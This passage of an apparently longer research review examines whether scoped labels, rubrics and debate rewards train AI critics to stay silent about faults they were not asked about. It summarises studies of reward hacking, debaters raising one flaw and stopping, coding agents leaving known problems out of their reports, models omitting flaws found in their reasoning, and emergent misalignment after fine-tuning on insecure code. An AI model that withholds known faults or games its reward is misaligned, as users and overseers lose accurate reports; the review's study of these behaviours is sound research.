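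Mahmoud and colleagues warn that this part of their analysis is correlational and doesn't establish that the balance of criteria caused the longer answers or the extra false claims. To test that, they suggest changing the weights or adding criteria that penalise specific faults, then retraining. They also trained only one model per configuration, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs.

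### Adding criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a chemistry question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric has one criterion, worth nine points, for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers say this and get full marks. One adds that the test is specific to carbon dioxide. The other adds that the calcium carbonate, which makes the water milky, dissolves slightly in acidic conditions.

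Rezaei and colleagues call the remark about acid technically accurate but unnecessary, so there the rubric fails to penalise irrelevance. The remark about specificity is wrong, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, but they treat it as a useful addition that deserves credit. The rubric doesn't list this error, and the answer still gets full marks.

Their method looks for missing criteria while training is under way:

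1. For each prompt, the model in training writes answers, and a comparison model writes others. The comparison model is either the original model or a slightly earlier version of the one in training.
2. Another language model reads the answers in pairs, along with the current rubric. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs that an answer is gaming the rubric, and turns them into new criteria with weights.
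3. After eight such comparisons, the language model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The grader scores the answers on the old and new criteria together, and the model updates on those scores.

Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason why this should help. Assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed criteria and some unlisted ones. The difference between the training step based on the listed criteria and the ideal step is then at most

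G × (total weight of the unlisted criteria)

where G measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's answers respond to changes in its parameters. Moving a criterion from the unlisted group to the rubric lowers this limit. The result assumes that the new criteria belong to the true reward. A criterion that gave credit for calling the limewater test specific to carbon dioxide would not, and adding it could make training worse.

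Adding new criteria during training improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's results on most tests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, was 46.4% with fixed human-written rubrics and 55.0% with the added criteria. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

Longer answers may account for much of the AlpacaEval gain. Adjusted for length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, or to 31.5% in the variant that used the original model for comparison. Adding the same general requirements to every rubric, without looking at the model's answers, gave 30.3%. Rezaei and colleagues also didn't count how often particular faults occurred before and after a criterion covered them, so the gains could come from rewarding good features that the old rubric missed, with no reduction in faults.

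Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) did track individual faults in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a counselling model on scores from a reward model, which was itself trained on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In another run, a language model periodically looked for habits that the reward model seemed to encourage and wrote penalties for them. The "Okay" habit spread in that run too, until a penalty covered it.

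This is closer to a causal test than the correlations in the medical study, because Baldo and colleagues changed the reward and observed the result. But the original reward had apparently been reinforcing the habit. A rubric that only omits a fault doesn't reinforce it, so the fault might spread more slowly or not at all.

### A critic trained on 24 features

The graders discussed so far were given a rubric but weren't trained on it. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a grader on rubric labels, which makes their study the closest in this group to scoped supervision. This critic scores the work of coding agents but doesn't write reviews. For each piece of work, from a user's request to the point where the agent stops, it predicts the chance of success and the values of 24 features.

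Thirteen of the features are faults in the agent's behaviour, such as testing too little or repeating a failed action. Nine describe the user's reaction and two describe technical failures, such as a network outage. OpenAI's o3 model labelled these features in about 150,000 pieces of real work.

Labels for success were much rarer. Wang and colleagues preferred to measure success by code survival, the share of the agent's code that remained in the final version of the project, but this measure was available for only about 4% of the work. They excluded missing outcomes from the loss instead of counting them as failures, so the part of the critic that predicts success learned only from work with a known outcome. The part that predicts features learned from all the work, except that most user features were also excluded when the user hadn't replied.

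The instructions told o3 to mark a feature as false when it was uncertain. If o3 found signs of insufficient testing but no clear evidence, the critic was trained to treat the testing as adequate. This probably makes the critic less likely to report subtle faults, even ones listed in the rubric.

The rubric has a catch-all feature for unlisted faults, "other agent issue", but it hardly worked. The critic's AUC on it was 0.47, compared with an average of 0.78 across features. AUC is the chance that the critic scores a random example with the feature higher than a random example without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Only 13 test examples (0.4%) had this label, so the 0.47 is a very rough estimate, and unrelated faults lumped together would be hard to learn anyway. Still, adding an "other" field to a schema doesn't ensure that a trained grader will use it well.

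Unlisted faults can also affect the critic's training through the success score. Users may remove an agent's code if it is bad for a reason outside the 24 features, and the critic can learn from that outcome. If training on the features had taught the critic to ignore everything else, its predictions of success might have become worse.

Adding the features had mixed results. It raised the AUC for predicting survival from 0.65 to 0.69 when only fully surviving code counted as a success, but the AUC fell to 0.54 and 0.51 under two other ways of scoring survival. The AUC for predicting whether the project accepted the change fell from 0.64 to 0.58. None of these figures separates work with listed faults from work with unlisted ones, so any of them could hide a loss on unlisted faults. Wang and colleagues warn that relying only on the critic's score could miss failures outside their rubric.

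The deletion experiment suggested for the image critic could also test for such a loss here. Repeated failed actions would be a good feature to delete from the labels, because the critic detected them best, with an AUC of 0.94. If the retrained critic then predicted a higher chance of success for repetitive work than a critic trained without any features, the incomplete labels would be a likely cause.

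Until someone runs a test like this, the evidence on graders shows only that a fixed list or schema limits what they report, with no learning involved. The studies by Mahmoud, Rezaei, Baldo and their colleagues examined neglect by models that write answers, and none had the trained model review an answer containing the faults it had started to produce. We therefore don't know whether a model that neglects a fault in its own work also stops reporting it in work by others.

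## Debaters who choose which flaw to raise

Debate is a training method that, unlike rubrics and labels, doesn't fix in advance which faults count. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models answer the same question and then take turns making short statements before a judge picks a winner. Training rewards each model for winning. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that a judge who couldn't check an answer alone can still reward the right one. In many later versions, one model proposes an answer and a critic attacks it.

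### How an unchallenged claim comes to count as true

In one of the proposal's examples, a debater called Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to some limit, and how many lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half to dispute, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

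Suppose Alice counts 27 primes up to 100, with 16 of them in the lower half. The true total is 25, but she has mistaken 49 (7 × 7) and 91 (7 × 13) for primes. Bob disputes the lower half, the debate narrows to 49, and Alice loses. Because Bob can follow only one line of argument, nobody mentions 91, and her count for the upper half stands unchallenged, as if both sides agreed on it.

Irving and colleagues explain this inference for a game in which two debaters describe a photograph that the judge can't see. Each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can win by revealing it, so if he doesn't, the judge can treat that as an admission that she told the truth. But if Alice lies about two pixels, Bob needs to reveal only one of them to win, so his silence about the other doesn't mean that he accepts her claim about it.

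### The argument that debate rewards selective reporting

The case for expecting selective reporting has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The critic earns a reward only for winning the verdict.
2. One serious flaw can be enough to win.
3. The critic has limited space.
4. Leaving out further flaws therefore costs the critic nothing.

If this is right, training would favour critics that name one flaw and stop. The critics might then do the same when a user asks for every problem.

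The first premise fits the debates that researchers have trained on. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to play both proposer and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The judge votes eight times, and the critic's reward is the share of votes that don't go to the proposer. Every vote is about whether the proposer's final answer is correct, so raising a second flaw increases the critic's reward only if it wins the critic more votes. A judge with different instructions could reward completeness. For example, Irving and colleagues suggest that the winner might be whoever said the most useful true thing.

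The second premise holds when the question is whether an answer is correct, since one number wrongly counted as prime makes a total of 27 wrong. It holds less well when the judgement depends on many small pieces of evidence, as when ten small faults together make an essay poor. Irving and colleagues propose that one debater summarise such evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, but they are unsure whether this works in general.

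Word limits are also meant to stop critics from winning by writing more. In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critiques without a word limit grew much longer and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. They then penalised critiques above 50, 100 or 150 words. Even 50 words are enough to name both faults in the shop function, so the limit mainly restricts how well a critic can argue for each one.

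### Two flaws and one verdict

Whether leaving out a flaw hurts the critic's chances depends on how the judge responds to a second point. Suppose the critic is attacking the claim that the shop function is ready to deploy, and that pointing out the SQL injection persuades the judge with probability 0.9, while pointing out the loop error persuades the judge with probability 0.6.

If the critic may make only one point and starts by choosing each flaw half the time, its average reward is 0.75. Critiques of the injection score 0.15 above that on average, and critiques of the loop score 0.15 below it. Training therefore makes the loop critique rarer. This raises the average towards 0.9, so the loop critique continues to score below it. The critic eventually almost never raises the loop error in this function, even though the error is real and raising it would usually win the debate.

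With room for both points, the result depends on the judge.

| Critique | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Injection only | 0.90 |
| Loop error only | 0.60 |
| Both, where each can persuade the judge independently | 0.96 |
| Both, where the loop error persuades the judge only if the injection does too | 0.90 |
| Both, where the critic loses if the judge rejects either point | 0.54 |

In the independent case, the critic loses only if both points fail, and the probability of that is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Leaving out the loop error then lowers the chance of winning by 0.06, so the argument's conclusion is false and training favours the fuller critique. But the incentive is weak. If each debate ends in a win or a loss, it takes about 140 debates with each critique for a difference of 0.06 to reach twice its standard error, compared with about 15 for the difference of 0.3 between the two single-point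 critiques. A length penalty above 0.06 would outweigh the benefit.

The last row follows from a rule that Irving and colleagues recommend. To keep debates short, they want a debater to win by refuting any one of an opponent's arguments. If the judge applies this rule strictly to the critic, each extra flaw the critic raises is another chance to lose.

So once training has settled, the critic will leave out the second flaw if it has room for only one, if the second adds nothing to its chance of winning, or if mentioning it would lower the critic's reward overall.

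Unlike a critic trained on security-only labels, a debating critic earns a reward for raising a loop error when that is a function's most convincing flaw. It learns to stop after its best point. It would stop raising a whole kind of flaw only if a more convincing one were always available, or if the judge never accepted that kind, perhaps because the judge couldn't follow the explanation.

### The reply, and where it fails

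A defender of debate can answer that the critic has a reason to raise whichever flaw wins, and that the winning flaw changes as the answer improves. If Alice removes 49 and returns with a total of 26, Bob's best move is to dispute the upper half, and the debate narrows to 91. The first verdict was also right without any mention of 91. Irving and colleagues don't intend users to read the debate as a list of faults. After training, the model can give its answer without a debate.

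Their one experiment supports the claim that a judge can reach the right verdict on little evidence. An image classifier given six random pixels from each handwritten digit identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won for 88.9% of the digits, even though the liar could use whichever false digit worked best.

The reply fails when the reader wants every fault repaired but doesn't hold a second debate. A developer who uses the critic as a code reviewer may fix the injection and deploy the function with its faulty loop. If the function had ten faults and each debate exposed one, finding them all would take ten debates, with a repair after each. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can still choose which true claims to present even when the verdict is correct.

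Some flaws would never come up, no matter how many debates took place. If Alice had counted 49 as a prime but missed 47, her total would have been right by accident. A judge who considers only the final answer, as in the study by Kenton and colleagues, should reject a critique of either mistake.

For silence to count as suppression, the critic must also be able to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) discusses arguments that break into many smaller claims, only one of them false, where neither debater can feasibly work out which.

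### What studies of trained debaters measured

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to debate questions about short stories. The judge could see only the passages that the debaters quoted, and the reward was the judge's confidence in the debater's side. Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points and increased the number of quoted words in the debaters' speeches by 96%.

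Refutation seemed to add little to judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time when two models argued opposite sides without seeing each other's speeches. Single-round debates, where no one could reply, led to equally accurate verdicts. The training may therefore have put little pressure on which flaw in the opponent's case a debater chose to attack.

More recent work on code and logic suggests that the critic's choice of which flaw to raise first matters. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rounds, in which the critic could have raised a second flaw, left the judge's performance essentially unchanged.

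In the mathematics study, debate training raised the model's peak accuracy to 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge scored answers without a critic. Kenton and colleagues also report that the critic often conceded that an answer was correct early in training, but rarely did later. It pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, but it also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Training therefore led to more objections to correct answers, many of them unhelpful. This is close to the opposite of silence, but it doesn't show whether the critic named more of the real flaws in wrong answers.

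That question is harder to settle because the prompts told the critic to find the "single, outcome-changing error" and ignore minor issues. A critique that names only one flaw could simply reflect those instructions. But the usual prompt also told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and the reward trained it to disregard that instruction. If naming several flaws had won many more votes, the reward might also have trained it to disregard the request for a single error. Kenton and colleagues don't report how many flaws each critique named.

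None of these studies counted the flaws that debaters left unraised. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note a broader gap in research on overseeing AI, which has mostly tested whether judges reach the right verdict and far less often whether they identify the actual problem. A critic can win with a false objection to an answer that is wrong for another reason.

Their datasets could help fill the gap. In the sets on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, experts assessed every sentence of each solution, so a solution can have several marked flaws. Researchers could ask a critic to list all the flaws in these solutions, both before and after debate training, and count how many of the marked sentences it names. They would also need to count its false objections.

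### A critic paid for one confirmed failure

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the judge's opinion with an external check. In one task, a model called the generator writes a short biography, and a critic names one claim in it that is probably wrong. A program then checks that claim against Wikipedia. The critic gets 1 if the claim is wrong and 0 otherwise, and the generator gets the opposite score. In a second task, the generator writes code, and the critic proposes a test that the code might fail.

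Wu and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion. Its score is therefore

min R(c) over all criteria c

where R(c) is 1 if the answer meets criterion c and 0 if it doesn't. One failure brings the minimum down to 0, and a second can't lower it any further. This is the premise that one flaw suffices, written as a formula.

To train the critic, Wu and colleagues sample several proposals for the same answer and check each separately. If a biography gets the birth year and an award wrong, two of four proposals might name the birth year, one the award, and one a fact that is correct. Training makes the first three more likely relative to the fourth. The critic is never penalised for naming the award, whereas a reward that penalised findings missing from a reference list would do so if the list omitted the award. But the critic earns nothing extra for covering both errors,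 so it can get the maximum reward by naming the birth year every time.

The generator also learns, which keeps the critic from settling on one kind of error. Once the generator gets birth years right, the critic is no longer rewarded for naming them. In the code task, Wu and colleagues also tried a critic that received no further training. As the generator adapted to this critic's tests, the share of them that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%. For a critic that kept learning, the share stayed above 39%. These figures measure precision, and the study doesn't report what share of all the errors either critic could name.

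The generator's results support the reply that repeated challenges can make up for incomplete ones. In eight-sentence biographies by the larger of two models, the average number of false facts fell from 12.0 to 3.0, while the number of correct facts rose from 22.5 to 24.3. A method that checked every fact during training left 3.8 false ones and needed nearly six times as many checks. Still, correcting a finished biography would require a list of about three errors, and this critic has learned to name one at a time.

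The check is also limited in scope, because it can confirm only that a fact stated in the biography is false. If the critic objected that a politician's biography left out a fraud conviction, the check couldn't confirm the objection, and training would treat it as a mistake. Further rounds wouldn't help, because the same objection would fail each time. So for problems the check can't confirm, this reward would discourage reporting much as security-only labels do, even though the critic is nominally free to raise anything.

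## Silence caused by a narrow request alone

A model reviewing code can leave out a loop error because the user asked about something else, even if it had no scoped training. Suppose a developer trains a model on injection-only labels and then asks it to check 100 functions for SQL injection, and it mentions only 5 of their 100 loop errors. If it mentioned 15 under the same request before training, the training explains about 10 of the 95 omissions.

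Narrow requests are common in practice. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) lists the review prompts used at the telecoms company. One covers only security, while another covers any significant issue, "regardless of category".

### A lung nodule and a more dangerous finding

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) measured how much a narrow request silences models with no scoped training for the task. Shin made 64 radiology texts by pairing each of eight descriptions of a lung nodule (a small growth) with each of eight unrelated, life-threatening findings, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air collapses a lung.

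Each model read every text with each of three prompts. The open prompt asked for all clinically significant findings, the focused prompt asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the exclusive prompt asked for the nodule only and forbade mentioning anything else. The table shows how often each model reported the dangerous finding.

| Model | Open | Focused | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
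| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column show models obeying an explicit instruction. The results for the focused prompt are more informative, because a doctor who asks about a nodule has not asked the model to keep quiet about a collapsed lung. A model that notices a collapsed lung should normally mention it under the norms that Anthropic and OpenAI publish.

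The models could do the task they were given. In a later run, GPT-4o completed the nodule work-up for 88% of the texts and GPT-4o mini for 91%, but they left out the dangerous finding in 80% and 81%. They reported it about 20% of the time, compared with 8% or 9% in the first run. Part of this difference may be because the judges in the first run read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer and could have missed warnings near the end. The models may also have changed in the three weeks between the runs.

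The 64 texts share a few templates, so they provide less evidence than 64 unrelated cases would. Allowing for this, Shin gives 95% intervals under the focused prompt of 0% to 23% for GPT-4o and 33% to 73% for Haiku. Two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and Haiku, judged the answers. They agreed closely, and leaving out Haiku's verdicts on its own answers changed no rate by more than 5 points. But Shin, the study's only author, checked a sample of the verdicts without an independent clinical expert. These weaknesses make the exact percentages uncertain, but they could hardly produce a difference as large as that between 100% and 20%.

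The effect was weaker when the danger was more obvious. In 36 driving texts, the models had to report on the vehicle ahead while there was a separate hazard, such as a child entering the road. They reported the hazard in 58% to 97% of cases under the focused prompt, and in 8% to 33% even when the prompt forbade doing so.

Shin also pasted a star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but mentioned it 96% of the time when asked to describe everything. The second prompt also asked for "anything unexpected or artificial", which strongly hints at the star. In images with nothing added, that prompt led GPT-4o to report an artificial object 36% of the time. An ordinary open prompt might lead it to report fewer stars and fewer false alarms.

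### The length of the answer

A narrow request might keep a model from mentioning other problems by giving it too much to do, or by making its answer too short to include anything else. To test these explanations, Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule from zero to three, using 24 of the radiology texts.

With no nodule questions, the models always reported the dangerous finding, and their answers averaged 1,770 characters. With one question, the average fell to 189 characters and the models almost never reported the finding. With three questions, the average rose to 1,046 characters and Haiku's reporting rate rose from 0% to 88%, though OpenAI's models still never mentioned the finding. Haiku's increase is evidence against the explanation that the work of answering questions kept the models from reporting the finding, because three questions should then have reduced reporting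 more than one did.

Shin concludes that the breadth of the answer matters more than the number of questions, but the experiment changed both together. Length also can't be the whole explanation if OpenAI's models stayed silent in longer answers. A cleaner test would keep one question and vary only the length of answer requested. Length also matters in scoped training, because training a critic on short labels can make its reviews shorter.

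### Differences between model families

Shin tested three larger models on the same 24 texts. Under the focused and exclusive prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the dangerous finding in at most 9% of cases, GPT-5 never reported it, and Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%. In one answer, Opus wrote that it couldn't "ethically ignore" the finding despite the nodule-only request. Opus still reported 96% of the findings when told that safety caveats were forbidden and that any mention of another finding would count as a failure.

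The zero result for GPT-5 is less certain than it looks, because the model often used its whole output allowance on reasoning and returned an empty answer. This left only nine usable comparisons for the focused prompt and 21 for the exclusive one. Nine omissions out of nine are compatible with a true reporting rate of up to about a third. The empty answers may also have come from the texts that the model reasoned about longest, perhaps because of the second finding.

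Shin suggests that companies differ in how much weight they give to following instructions and to reporting dangers when they train their models. The study didn't test this, and the models also differ in size, age and many other ways. If the suggestion is right, earlier training causes the silence and the narrow request only triggers it.

The contrast at least shows that a capable model can still report problems outside a narrow request. It also affects which model to use in an experiment. GPT-4o's reporting rate under the focused prompt is already close to zero, so an experiment could miss even a strong effect of scoped training. Opus 4.8's rate is high enough for a drop to be measurable.

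### A second critic

Shin then tried adding a critic. GPT-4o mini wrote nodule reports for the 24 texts and mentioned none of the dangerous findings. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given each report with the original text and told to flag any critical finding the report had left out, flagged all 24.

The critic raised three false alerts on 24 similar texts without a dangerous finding (12.5%). In one, it disputed the advice about the nodule, and in the other two it objected that the report had omitted a reassuring statement. It did not invent an emergency in any of them.

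The perfect score is less surprising because the critic's instruction was close to the open prompt, under which every model in the main test, including GPT-4o mini, already reported nearly everything. This test therefore shows that a second, broader request recovers the findings, but not that the request has to go to a different model.

False alerts could also outnumber real ones where dangerous findings are rare. If 20 of 1,000 scans contained one, a critic with these rates would raise 20 correct alerts and about 122 false ones. Radiologists face a similar trade-off with incidental findings, which fall outside the purpose of the scan. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a review, notes that radiologists are typically expected to report such findings, although many need no action and can lead to needless worry and treatment.

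### People who miss the unexpected

Shin's title refers to inattentional blindness, a person's failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on a task. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews the medical evidence. In the best-known study, 20 of 24 radiologists searching CT scans for lung nodules missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. More than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. In another study, 33 of 50 radiologists searching for nodules failed to report a large breast mass.

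*Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) is the closest human parallel to Shin's experiment because it used written reports. Ninety physicians looked for abnormalities in four radiology reports, one of which contained a sentence that didn't belong. 75% of them flagged the sentence when it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, but only 22% did when it was a routine remark about a patient's pupils. Kates and colleagues acknowledge that some physicians may have noticed the sentence without mentioning it. The pupils were normal, so a physician listing abnormalities had little reason to mention the remark.

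The usual explanation for the human effect is limited attention. In Shin's main test, however, the language models received the whole text under every prompt, so the request may have changed what they wrote rather than what they took in. Shin didn't examine the models' internal processing, and their success under the open prompt shows only that they could detect the finding when asked for everything. They may not have detected it while working on the nodule. The human effect may not be pure blindness either, since *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) found that people who miss an object keep some sensitivity to its features.

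Radiologists also tend to miss a second abnormality after finding a first, which resembles a critic that stops after the injection. Researchers in the 1960s thought the first discovery satisfied radiologists and made them stop looking. According to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (2021), the first test of this idea, some 30 years later, found that radiologists spent as long on images with several abnormalities as on images with one. A newer experiment with imitation medical images, *Satisfaction of search* (2026), did link missed second targets to stopping early.

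Hults and colleagues think that missing a second target and missing something unexpected may have different causes. Tests of vigilance and attention help predict who misses a second target, but measures of cognitive ability hardly predict who misses an unexpected object. A critic has already read all the code when it starts to write, so its stopping early could have yet another cause.

### Problems that coding agents don't anticipate

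Shin's texts state the dangerous finding, whereas a programmer or reviewer usually has to work out that a fault exists. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, tested this harder skill with Foresight-SWE, 212 tasks from 35 open-source projects. In each case, a developer's change had introduced a defect that someone fixed later, typically after about three months. An agent received a description of the original task but no hint of the defect. Tests then checked whether its code did the task and whether it avoided the defect.

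Eleven models completed the original task in 60.7% of cases on average, but completed it without the defect in only 14.8%. The best, Claude Opus 5, did so in 24.5%. One task involved a Python generator, which a program can read only once. The requested change made the program read it twice, and the second reading returned nothing. A one-line change would have prevented this, but all eleven models missed it.

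When Patel and colleagues described the defects to five of the models and asked for repairs, the models succeeded in 91.2% of cases. The same five had originally completed the task and avoided the defect in 19.9%. The repair test didn't require them to do the original task as well, so a fairer comparison is the share of defect tests that their original code passed, which averaged 27.6%. The models could evidently write most of the repairs, but that doesn't mean they had noticed the defects and kept quiet.

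Patel and colleagues also tried to make three agents look beyond the request. They used a "proactive" prompt to ask the agents to anticipate edge cases (unusual inputs or conditions) without redesigning unrelated code. In a separate trial, the agent reviewed its finished code and repaired any problems it found.

| Agent | Instruction | Original task completed | Task completed and defect avoided |
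|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Task only | 84.4% | 18.4% |
| | Proactive prompt | 82.5% | 31.6% |
| | Self-review | 69.8% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Task only | 77.8% | 24.5% |
| | Proactive prompt | 75.5% | 32.5% |
| | Self-review | 68.4% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Task only | 59.9% | 17.0% |
| | Proactive prompt | 44.8% | 13.7% |
| | Self-review | 57.1% | 18.4% |

The proactive prompt helped GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 avoid defects but lowered their scores on the original task by about two points. Sonnet 5 got worse on both measures. In one case, Opus 5 avoided a defect in how a program closes its network connections, but it also tidied up other code and broke the feature it was supposed to deliver. Self-review helped all three agents avoid defects, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost 15 points on the original task. The scoring doesn't penalise unnecessary precautions unless they break a test,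 so it may understate the downsides of looking further.

With a broader request, models reported nearly every dangerous finding in Shin's texts, but even the best result in Foresight-SWE was below 36%. Most of the coding failures therefore look like failures to anticipate the defect. Some could still be failures to act or report, because an agent would get no credit for mentioning a risk in its closing message if it didn't handle that risk in the code.

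### Known problems missing from the answer

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paused agents during 37 coding tasks and asked them factual questions about their own work. The agents answered 93.6% correctly. A language model could answer 52.0% of the questions when it saw only the agents' reports to the user, compared with 92.7% when it saw the full record. In one task, an agent found that changing a password could cause a server error on another device for some sites, but its reports didn't convey the condition that triggered the error.

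Two language models labelled a sample of these questions and agreed that about two-thirds were relevant to a supervisor's decisions. On those, the difference was still 36 points. Two people who examined a different sample estimated that more than half of the missing information concerned events that the reports did mention, but in too little detail. No one had told the agents to report on only one kind of problem, so models can leave out things they know even without a narrow request.

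The same is true when the omitted problem is in the question itself. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 3,146 questions with flaws that made them unanswerable, such as a text that contradicted its image. Across five models with visible reasoning, an average of 46% of the flaws that a model identified in its reasoning were missing from its answer. RPCBench found similar omissions when requests for recommendations contained faulty premises.

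The share ranged from 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 68% for Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision, although the five models identified flaws at similar rates in their reasoning. As in Shin's study, the models differed more in what they reported than in what they could detect. The 46% includes answers in which the model silently corrected the flaw, which some users might not mind. Li and colleagues didn't vary the scope of the request, so their benchmark can't show how much a narrower request would increase the share. It does show that a training experiment may start with a model that already withholds some of what it detects.

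### What a training experiment has to control for

The experiment must test the model before training with every prompt used afterwards. It also needs the control copy described earlier, trained on the same critiques with every loop corrected. Suppose the three versions of the model review 100 new functions, each with one loop error.

| Version of the model | Reported under an open prompt | Reported when asked about injections |
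|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 15 |
| Trained with corrected loops | 70 | 12 |
| Trained with unlabelled loop errors | 40 | 5 |

Under the open prompt, the last version reports 40 fewer errors than the original model. The control copy saw no unlabelled errors and still reports 10 fewer, so the incomplete labels account for the other 30. The experimenter would still have to check that the model can detect those 30 errors. Under the narrow prompt, the two trained versions differ by 7 reports, which could be chance.

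Both trained copies should see the same training prompt, because stating the scope there might change what a model learns from the same labels. The open prompt should be worded differently from the training prompt and shouldn't hint at loops the way Shin's image prompt hinted at the star. The judges should read each review to the end, because a model is most likely to add a warning about something else after it has answered the main request.

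## Stating the scope in the training prompt

Developers who can't obtain complete labels can still change the training prompts. If the prompt states that the labels cover only SQL injection, training on a label that leaves out the loop error should change the model's behaviour less. The benefit depends partly on how broadly the silence learned in training would otherwise generalize.

### How far learned silence might spread

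A critic trained on injection-only labels might stay silent about other problems only under prompts like those in its training, or it might do so in every kind of review, including reviews of essays or medical notes. It might even learn to withhold problems in general, and stop warning users about flaws in their plans.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior well outside that task. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, which Betley and others discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

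*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on harmless answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. So well-meant scoped labels may still have broad effects.

Anthropic has a similar concern about its own training. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues write that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. In their example, if Claude were taught to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, it might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. By the same reasoning, a critic trained to pass over serious bugs might conclude that it doesn't care whether the code works. The constitution presents the claim about broad effects as Anthropic's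 current understanding and doesn't report an experiment.

Other results suggest that the effects often appear mainly in contexts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Even when 90% of GPT-4o's fine-tuning data was insecure code and the rest was harmless chat, its misalignment stayed below 0.4% under ordinary prompts, but it rose to 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. A critic could likewise pass a test with ordinary questions and still stay silent about problems outside its scope whenever someone gives it code.

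Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained Qwen3-8B directly on examples of omission. In one example, a user who hasn't exercised for 12 years asks which hotel to book for a marathon next month. If the developer's instructions mentioned that nobody would review the answer, the training answer discussed only the hotel. Otherwise, it began by warning the user about the marathon. The model learned both responses.

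The omission didn't visibly spread. Across ten kinds of probe, with 100 answers each, the model omitted the warning no more often than a control model that had always been trained to warn. But the training data explicitly taught the model to give warnings under other prompts, so this result doesn't show whether the omission would spread in a critic trained only on scoped labels, which gets no such examples.

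In a further, more informative experiment, Kane and colleagues fine-tuned 5% of each model's parameters on 450 answers that left out risks under ordinary prompts. The model that already omitted risks in one context learned to omit them in general faster than the control did, so learning to omit risks under one kind of prompt may make it easier to learn to omit them under others. It didn't seem to help with other kinds of withholding, though. For this model, the small amount of fine-tuning worked about as well as full fine-tuning would have for teaching it to omit risks, but not for teaching it to ignore flaws in a user's reasoning. This is mild evidence against a general habit of withholding, at least in a small model.

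### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

A scoping instruction is a sentence in the training prompt stating that the labels cover only the named problem. The developer includes it during training and removes it when deploying the critic.

When the prompt states the scope, the model can match the label by following that instruction, which it can already do; otherwise, it can match the label only by becoming less inclined to mention loop errors. The earlier calculation for marked prompts relied on exhaustive labels to teach the model when to report everything. Here there may be no exhaustive labels, and the hope is that the model keeps its earlier reporting habits.

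Two groups independently tested the general idea in 2025 and agreed to call it inoculation prompting. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer identifies an unwanted behaviour in the training answers.
2. The developer adds a request for that behaviour to the training prompts and leaves the answers as they are.
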